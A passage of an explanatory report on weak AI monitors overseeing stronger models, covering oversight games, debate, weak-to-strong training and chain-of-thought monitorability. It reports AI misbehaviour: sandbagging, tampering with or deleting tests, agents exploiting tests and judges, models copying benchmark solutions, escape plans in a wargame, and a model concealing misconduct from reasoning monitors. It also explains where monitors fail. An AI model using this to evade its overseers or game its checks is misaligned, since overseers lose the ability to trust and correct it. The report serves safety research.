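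Pandit and colleagues also found that all three frontier models caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, more easily than those of the other two. This extends the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' results to stronger models, though the comparison covers only three solvers.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A model can check a proof by working through it, but it cannot use reasoning alone to check a fact such as last year's football results. It has to recognise the correct answer, whereas producing the fact requires recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how these two abilities develop. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. As training went on, they asked the models both to supply each fact and to judge a proposed answer.

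The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. The advantage of checking appeared mainly at intermediate amounts of training, because models with too little training could do neither and most models with enough could do both. The training loss, the error measure that developers usually watch, did not show when this advantage appeared. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more gradually.

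They found the same stages in models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families by asking about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recall and recognise recent facts that many sources had covered. For less familiar facts, they could often recognise the right answer without being able to supply it, and for the most obscure ones they could do neither. If an agent uses a software library that hardly appears in the monitor's training data, the monitor may have no advantage in checking.

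Davidson and colleagues found a different problem when they trained the models on a new answer to an old question. The models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A monitor could similarly approve an encryption method that experts no longer consider safe, even if it would recommend a newer method when asked. Developers who use an older model as the trusted monitor would do well to give it current documentation.

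### Combining weak checkers

A developer with several weak monitors can combine their judgements. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 33 checkers of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were ordinary language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which score the quality of answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question, and the checkers had to pick a correct one.

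Averaging the checkers' scores produced results up to 11.2 points worse than weighting the checkers by reliability. The success rates of individual checkers differed by as much as 37.5 points, but a plain average gives the worst checker as much weight as the best. The checkers also scored answers on different scales, and many rated wrong answers too highly.

Learning good weights usually requires many questions with known answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned the weights from labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. Their method, Weaver, needs few labels because it estimates each checker's reliability mainly from how often the checkers agree. It also discards the worst checkers and converts all scores to a common form.

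How often checkers agree can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose half the answers are right, and checkers A, B and C make independent errors and are each as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. On a range of reasoning and mathematics tasks, Weaver picked a right answer 87.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, answered correctly.

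This calculation goes wrong when models share blind spots. If B and C make some of the same mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of answers, the method estimates 97% for B, 82% for C and 75% for A, even though A is the best of the three. Such overlap seems common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

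Weaver also needs an estimate of the share of answers that are right, which it gets from a small labelled sample. That is easy for exam questions, but harmful code changes are so rare in the coding example that a random 1% sample would usually contain none. The experiment also involved little or no capability gap, since the largest checkers were about the size of the model they checked.

### When the automatic check is wrong

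Running tests on a program seems more reliable than asking a model to judge it. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding models, gives a model a description of a real software problem and uses hidden tests to check whether the fix it writes is correct. The tests come from the change that human programmers originally made.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that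 the description left out. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Only flagged tasks were reviewed this closely, so the real share could be higher. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That count does not cover tests that are too easy to pass.

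For an overseer, tests that accept bad work are more dangerous than tests that reject good work. The engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests. The AI-assisted review found this in only 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A model may be worse at noticing that a test is missing than at seeing that an existing test is too strict.

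Models can also cheat on such tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The most recent evidence on frontier models comes from *VerifierBench*, in which 19 models wrote programs to check solutions, based on each task's instructions. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. Its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. The 19 models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions and accepted 21% to 70% of valid ones.

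These programs were too strict, whereas the weak checkers in *Hard2Verify* were too lenient. This is probably because a plausible argument can fool a checker that reads a finished solution, while a program written in advance has to allow for every valid way of doing the task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program listed the operations an agent was allowed to use but left out a harmless look-up, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

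The benchmark's creators also found faults in the tests they had collected from other benchmarks, and dropped 45 of 267 tasks. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passed. Researchers who measure a monitor's detection rate against such tests may count correct warnings as false alarms and missed errors as correct approvals.

### Honest errors and known answers

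Apart from some test cases that researchers constructed, these studies measure honest errors on questions with known answers. The solvers were trying to answer correctly and had no reason to hide flaws from the checker. As with the timing faults discussed earlier, the detection rate for honest errors does not set a minimum detection rate for deliberate ones.

A monitor that catches flaws planted by researchers may do worse on the errors that models actually make. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot false references, found that two models caught 72% to 73% of the references that GPT-5.1 had made up. They caught 87% to 94% of those that researchers had made by altering real references. Detection rates were highest, at 92% to 100%, for entries designed to fool the checkers, perhaps because the methods used to design them were crude.

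A known answer also lets researchers check only whether the work is correct, not whether it is harmless. To test whether a monitor catches harmful work, they need examples of such work and some agreement on what counts as harmful, which is harder to obtain than an answer key.

Wrong answers were also common in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues tried to give checkers equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and 42% of the steps in *Hard2Verify* were wrong. GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 6% looks excellent when errors are this common, but it would produce about 300 false flags a day on the coding agent's changes.

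## Experiments in which a weaker model oversees a stronger opponent

In those studies, nearly all the models that wrote answers were trying to be right. An untrusted model may try to make its overseer fail, and extra ability might help it hide a flaw more than it helps a monitor find one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared the two effects by having 14 language models play four games against one another. Each model played sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as an opponent trying to defeat it.

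### Separate ratings for overseer and opponent

Engels and colleagues expressed the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. The overseer wins with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))*

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half its games. With a 200-point lead, it wins 76%, and with a 400-point lead, it wins 91%, or ten wins for every loss.

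Engels and colleagues gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model that is good at finding flaws may be bad at hiding them. They chose the ratings that best fitted the results of all the pairs. To measure general ability, they used the models' ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The capability gap is the difference between two models' Arena ratings. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The measure is rough, since some models may win votes by writing what people like to read.

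### Flat, rising and flat again

Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game of oversight to stay flat at first as general ability grows, then rise in roughly a straight line, then flatten again. At the low end, someone who doesn't know how the pieces move loses every game of chess, and being slightly cleverer makes no difference. Skill levels off again when the player has nothing left to improve, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

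All three stages appeared in a simple game called Counting to 21. Two players take turns to count on by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Programs from the weakest models often broke the rules, those from mid-range models improved with the models' general ability, and those from the strongest models played perfectly. The player who starts can always win, however capable the opponent, by saying "1" and then ending successive turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21.

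Ideally, a weak overseer would have a task like this one, in which it moves first and needs only enough ability to play its part perfectly. Checking a round trip through 20 towns is such a task. The slopes of the two curves matter for tasks that don't fit this description, such as reading an agent's code.

### Who gains more in each game

In *Mafia*, five overseers and one opponent talk and vote, and the overseers try to identify the opponent. In *Debate*, two copies of the opponent argue for different answers to a question, and the overseer picks the answer it believes. In *Backdoor Code*, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a short program that must still pass its normal tests, and the overseer judges whether the program contains one. In *Wargames*, the two sides write plans for a story in which an AI tries to escape from a company, and a third model narrates five months of events and declares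 the winner.

| Game | Overseer's rating as its ability grows | Opponent's rating as its ability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Rises | Stays roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays roughly flat |

The overseer gained more from added ability in three of the four games. The exception, Backdoor Code, is the game most like the company's coding agent and its monitor.

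Overseers had a clear advantage in Backdoor Code. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents did better because they produced a working fault more often, though their working faults were no harder to detect. Weaker opponents often failed in all five attempts the rules allowed, which counted as a win for the overseer.

So both the head start and the steep slope in this game partly measure programming skill. Models have become much better programmers since Engels and colleagues ran the games in early 2025, and a current model's attempts would presumably fail less often. The overseer would lose the part of its head start that came from those failures, though the opponent's curve should also flatten once nearly every attempt works. That would leave the detection rate for working faults, which didn't fall as the opponents got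 stronger.

Two features of the game make it easier than real monitoring. The rules don't penalize flagging a clean program, so an overseer that flagged everything would win every time. The faults were also simple. Engels and colleagues note that a human reviewer would usually find them obvious, and that real code bases offer more places to hide something than a single-file program.

In Debate, Engels and colleagues consider the debaters' flat curve promising because it suggests that a specialised overseer could withstand very persuasive models. The curve was similar for three of the four question sets, and on the fourth neither side's rating changed much. But one of the two debaters always argues for the right answer, so a stronger model makes both sides more persuasive, and the flat curve may mean only that the two effects cancel out. A monitor reading an agent's explanation of its own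 code has only one side of the argument. Like the debate theorems, the game also leaves out debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge.

Opponents in Wargames escaped often, but more capable ones did no better than weaker ones. Engels and colleagues made the rules stricter several times, but this pattern did not change much. This may be because strong and weak opponents proposed similar kinds of plan. The researchers don't treat the escape rate as a forecast, because writing a plan for a story is very different from carrying it out.

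### How large a gap a head start covers

Suppose the overseer leads by *A* rating points when both models have the same general ability, and the opponent gains *m* rating points for each point of capability gap *D*. The overseer then wins with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^((mD − A) / 400))*

With a head start of 200 points and a gap of 400, the overseer wins 76% of the time if *m* is 0, 50% if *m* is 0.5 and 24% if *m* is 1. If the gap grows to 800, it wins 76%, 24% and 3% of the time.

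A structural advantage gives the overseer a head start, *A*. Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning or request another sample may raise *A*, but that lead still shrinks at a rate of *m* as the agent gets stronger. The overseer's chances fall to even when the capability gap reaches *A*/*m*, so doubling *A* or halving *m* doubles that gap. A few measures can instead reduce *m*. If the company accepts only code with a machine-checked proof that it opens no undeclared network connection, a stronger agent is no better than a weak one at getting such a connection through.

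Even odds are far too low for most purposes, and the overseer needs a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of games and about 1,200 to win 99.9%. Each further tenfold reduction in failures takes another 400 points. Engels and colleagues mention US nuclear safety standards, which allow reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A failure rate of one game in 10,000 would require a lead of about 1,600 points.

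The formula describes an overseer that stays the same while its opponent improves. A company can also keep the gap constant by replacing the monitor whenever it upgrades the agent, but the head start may still change. Suppose the opponent gains one rating point per point of general ability and the overseer gains half a point. With a head start of 200 and a constant gap of 100, the overseer wins 64% of games today. After both models gain 400 points of general ability, the head start is zero and the overseer wins 36%. A constant gap prevents this decline only if the overseer's curve is at least as steep as the opponent's, as it was in every game except Backdoor Code.

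### Nested oversight

A developer could also divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. In *nested* oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the developer treats the second model as trusted and has it oversee a third, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use.

Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. Suppose both curves have a slope of 1, the overseer has a head start of 400 points and the total gap is 400. Overseeing the strongest model directly succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, all three steps succeed 56% of the time.

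When the overseer has no head start, extra steps lower the success rate. At the same gap, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case if both slopes are 1. They also find that as the head start becomes very large, the best number of steps for a gap of *D* approaches *D* × ln 10 / 400, which is about two for a gap of 400 and nine for a gap of 1,500.

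At a gap of 400, this method gave a success rate of 51.7% for Debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The rates fall as the gap widens. Debate's figure is less impressive than the comparison suggests, because a judge choosing at random between two answers is right half the time.

The figures are also extrapolations, since the largest gap between any two models in the games was 274 Arena points, not 400. Engels and colleagues considered only steps of equal size and note that a better arrangement might succeed more often. More fundamentally, the games measure whether an overseer catches or stops its opponent, and catching or stopping a model doesn't make it trustworthy. If the monitor catches the coding agent planting a fault, the company has learned not to promote that agent to overseer, but nested oversight also needs a way to produce a stronger model that deserves trust.

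### Training a strong model on weak labels

One approach is to train the stronger model on the weaker one's judgements. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced this method and found that a strong model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learned from. A likely reason is that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so it can learn which task to perform even from labels with many mistakes.

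Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

*(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)*

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

In more recent work at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, though this result may carry over very little.

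The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their leading methods failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, and they had tried only one simple way of doing it. The agents also exploited the tests. In mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could predict the labels without learning anything from the weak teacher.

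*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model trained by a weaker one may become confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. After testing four training methods on two sets of preference data, it suggests that variation in the strong model's confidence scores could serve as an early warning. In nested oversight, a blind spot in the first monitor may therefore pass to the next one, which will be more capable and no less confident.

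### Debates with a weak judge

The debate game of Engels and colleagues compares judges with one another, but it doesn't show whether hearing a debate helps a judge. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results on this question. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked weak judges questions about texts that only the debaters could read. Debates between stronger models helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

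Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than helping it verify an answer. They used newer models and gave the judge the whole problem. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it. In *consultancy*, the judge saw only this defence. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the strong model that read the solution and said whether it agreed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

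The judges' score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The table shows how many more points the judge scored when a critic took part than in consultancy.

| Strong model | Judge | Tasks that each solves alone | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
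| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. But a critic made Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight, much better at judging a model that solved five in eight. The size of the capability gap did not determine which pairs benefited.

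Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairs that gained and the two that did not. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The judge gpt-oss-20B, which had done well at checking olympiad proofs, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it heard one. In all five pairs the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone did not predict which pairs would gain.

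Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the gain from the critic's first statement. For the coding agent, this suggests a low-compute arrangement in which a strong model criticises each change once and the trusted monitor reads the criticism before scoring the change.

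That arrangement depends on the critic's honesty. Elasky and colleagues let both debaters argue for what they believed, and neither had a reason to mislead the judge. In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. A judge that relies so much on a critic might also miss a flaw if the critic kept quiet about it to protect the agent. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs and present their explanation as a hypothesis.

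*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a real opponent. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and one copy had to defend a false statement. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who heard a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, did not improve.

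Weaker AI judges were less dependable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. It had often started with the right answer, but a much stronger model persuaded it to abandon that answer even though an equally strong model was defending it. This suggests that letting a small monitor read a capable agent's explanations is risky. A developer could have the monitor score how suspicious each change is before and after reading the explanation, and treat a sharp drop in the score as a reason to audit.

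Adding judges did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues formed panels of judges, instructing some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone had a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. Simple voting also did better than forcing identical judges to agree. A developer with several monitors therefore has good reason to record each monitor's score before the monitors see one another's views.

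Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, which puts more pressure on the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate did less reward hacking than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

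## Measurements of what a monitor learns from actions, reasoning and internal signals

In those experiments, the researchers decided what each overseer could read. A company makes the same choice for its monitor, which can use three kinds of evidence. An agent's *actions* are the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Its *chain of thought* is the text it writes before acting. Its *activations* are the numbers its network computes while processing each word, and a small classifier called a *probe* can search them for signs of misconduct.

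Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its own change would have failed. A monitor that reads only actions sees the deletion but can't tell whether the agent thought the test was out of date or wanted to get a bad change through. If the chain of thought contains "this test will expose the problem, so I'll remove it", the monitor no longer has to guess. Understanding that sentence takes much less skill than working out what the deleted test did, so a weak monitor may gain more from the reasoning than a strong one.

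### What reasoning adds to actions

In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor what was then its most advanced reasoning model during training. GPT-4o was the weaker model, and it had received written instructions but no special training. The agent had to complete partly written software so that all the tests passed, but it could also make them pass by tampering with them. GPT-4o was very good at spotting the tampering when it read the agent's reasoning and actions together, and much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that training a model against such a monitor makes the model's reasoning less informative.

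How much a monitor gains from seeing a model's reasoning depends on the type of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of its newest model, concludes that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtle misconduct is harder to detect from actions alone. A model that deliberately does badly on a task (*sandbagging*) can leave the same record of actions as a model that cannot do the task. For example, if the company's agent fails to find a security flaw, its commands won't show whether it tried.

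### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of tests in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of them publicly. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three types:

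- In an *intervention* test, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a *process* test, only a few methods can solve the task, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

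For Guan and colleagues, monitorability requires the reasoning to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it. The reasoning doesn't have to describe everything the model computed. A model doing long multiplication, for example, can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because any monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. But a weaker monitor shares less of the model's knowledge, so it may be unable to follow a chain of thought that is complete enough for a stronger monitor.

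The tests are scored by *g-mean²*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

*g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)*

A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

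However, the metric does not account for the base rate. The monitor in the earlier table of thresholds scores 0.89 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which produces more alarms than its reviewers can check, but only 0.39 at the threshold that suits 50 audits a day.

Intervention tests need a further correction, because a model may have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 30% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 50 of every 80 hinted answers, or 62.5%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score, which divides the monitor's flag rate by this share. A monitor that flags the hint's influence in half of the hinted answers would score 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%.

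Chance can distort this calculation. Guan and colleagues ran each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. Even when an intervention has no effect, the runs with it will contain more of the hinted answers almost half the time. The original method kept all these questions, so it penalized the monitor for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to measure monitorability.

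This correction changed the interpretation of an apparent fall in monitorability in a sandbagging test during a large training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor with hardly anything to detect. A company that tracks only the number of flags faces the same ambiguity, because flags become rarer both when an agent behaves better and when it stops writing about its misconduct.

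On average across these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Models were also generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. A company can therefore make its agent somewhat easier to monitor by having it reason for longer, provided the agent writes down something relevant.

### Whether a person could follow the reasoning

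Google DeepMind has developed a simpler check that needs no examples of misconduct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A text can score well on one and badly on the other, as when a proof written in code includes every step but is unreadable to that person, or a clear sentence skips the difficult step.

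The study used only hard problems that the model had solved. On an easy problem, a model may reach its answer without writing anything useful and then add a justification. On a hard enough problem, it needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer. This need is the main reason to expect written reasoning to be informative, and it applies only to tasks that the model cannot do without writing.

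Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense sharply lowered the legibility score. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score, often without affecting legibility. They then graded five leading models of the time on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Average legibility was between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum, and coverage was between 95.3% and 99.4%. In some of the lapses, GPT-OSS 120B gave answers that its reasoning had never mentioned.

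These scores are reassuring about the models' default behavior, but Emmons and colleagues did not test whether a model could conceal something if it tried, and they recommend separate tests for that. Their choice of problems also excludes sandbagging, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer never enters the sample.

### Weak readers of difficult reasoning

Complete and readable reasoning helps a monitor only if the monitor can judge it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were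 sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

Eight monitors then read the solutions without an answer key. The last column follows from the other two:

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.36 |
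| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.08 |

The two Qwen models did about as well as chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest detection rate only because it flagged nearly everything. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its result probably understates its ability. Even the better monitors often flagged a flawed solution without identifying the right step, so a human reviewer would often receive a correct flag with a wrong explanation. On average, the eight monitors identified the exact first error in only 26% of flawed solutions.

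GPT-4o's success in the March 2025 study is consistent with these results because the tasks were different. GPT-4o could look for signs that the agent meant to cheat, whereas the physics monitors had to find a mistake that the solver had not noticed. A weak monitor can therefore learn a lot from reasoning in which an agent openly describes a shortcut, but very little from reasoning with an error in a difficult technical step.

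Yeadon and colleagues also gave the monitors the correct answer, as many tests of monitoring do. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 80%, partly because the monitors flagged fewer sound solutions. They also detected more errors, but mainly in solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. They became no better at finding errors in solutions with the right final answer, and may have become worse. A rule that only checked the final answer against the correct one would have scored 89%.

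In a further experiment, the researchers left the flawed solutions unchanged but told the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. Strong monitors were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer key and 19% when given the false key. In many cases, monitors accepted a solution in which they had previously found the exact error.

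A coding agent's message that "all tests passed" is useful evidence, but a monitor that sees it first may likewise read the agent's reasoning less critically. A company could have the monitor record a score before seeing the test results. The company should also evaluate the monitor without answer keys, since a live monitor won't have them.

The finding about right answers with faulty reasoning is less certain than the others because it is based on only 24 solutions. The argument for the answer depended on the error in only two of them, and all the errors were honest mistakes.

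### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor for both models, so in Astra's case a weaker model was monitoring a stronger one. The monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only actions, but worse at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the reasoning or saw both. With reasoning alone, the difference narrowed when Astra wrote more.

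OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, including chains of thought that were empty or nearly so. At the same "medium" setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol. In two tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In these cases, the researchers' change to the task influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that did not mention the change. The comparisons also don't rule out that some of the difference arises because Sol can interpret its own style of reasoning more easily.

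The better results from actions reflect a real improvement in two tests, where Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often. But in another test, Astra scored better because it concealed the same violation less skilfully than Sol did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It used mathematics competition problems and estimated how long people would need to solve the ones that each model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But if the result is roughly right and extends to other work, Astra can do many tasks without the written reasoning that Sol needed, and a monitor that reads only reasoning would have nothing to check when Astra does them that way.

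Astra also has more control over what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Months earlier, OpenAI had published an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

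Such control does not always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the type of monitorability test. OpenAI treats control as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to pursue its own goals.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misconduct, monitors that read only its reasoning often missed it. Sensitive monitors that also read its actions caught nearly all sabotage but could not reliably detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. This fits the earlier distinction between destructive and subtle misconduct. If the reasoning stops being informative, a monitor can still catch an agent that copies a password, but it may miss one that is sandbagging.

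Astra still needs to reason in writing for some tasks. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it could solve only with a long chain of thought, as secret side tasks during ordinary programming work. A monitor that read everything and looked for unrelated mathematics always detected them. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. That limit depends on the model, and it changed a lot between Sol and Astra.

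Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, but OpenAI does not yet know why. It is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning did not cause the increase, and quite confident that changes in the network's design did not either. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped* design, in which text passes through the same layers several times so the model can compute more before writing its next word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried mainly about the precedent, because if other companies adopt and extend the design, models could do more of their reasoning where no monitor can read it as text.

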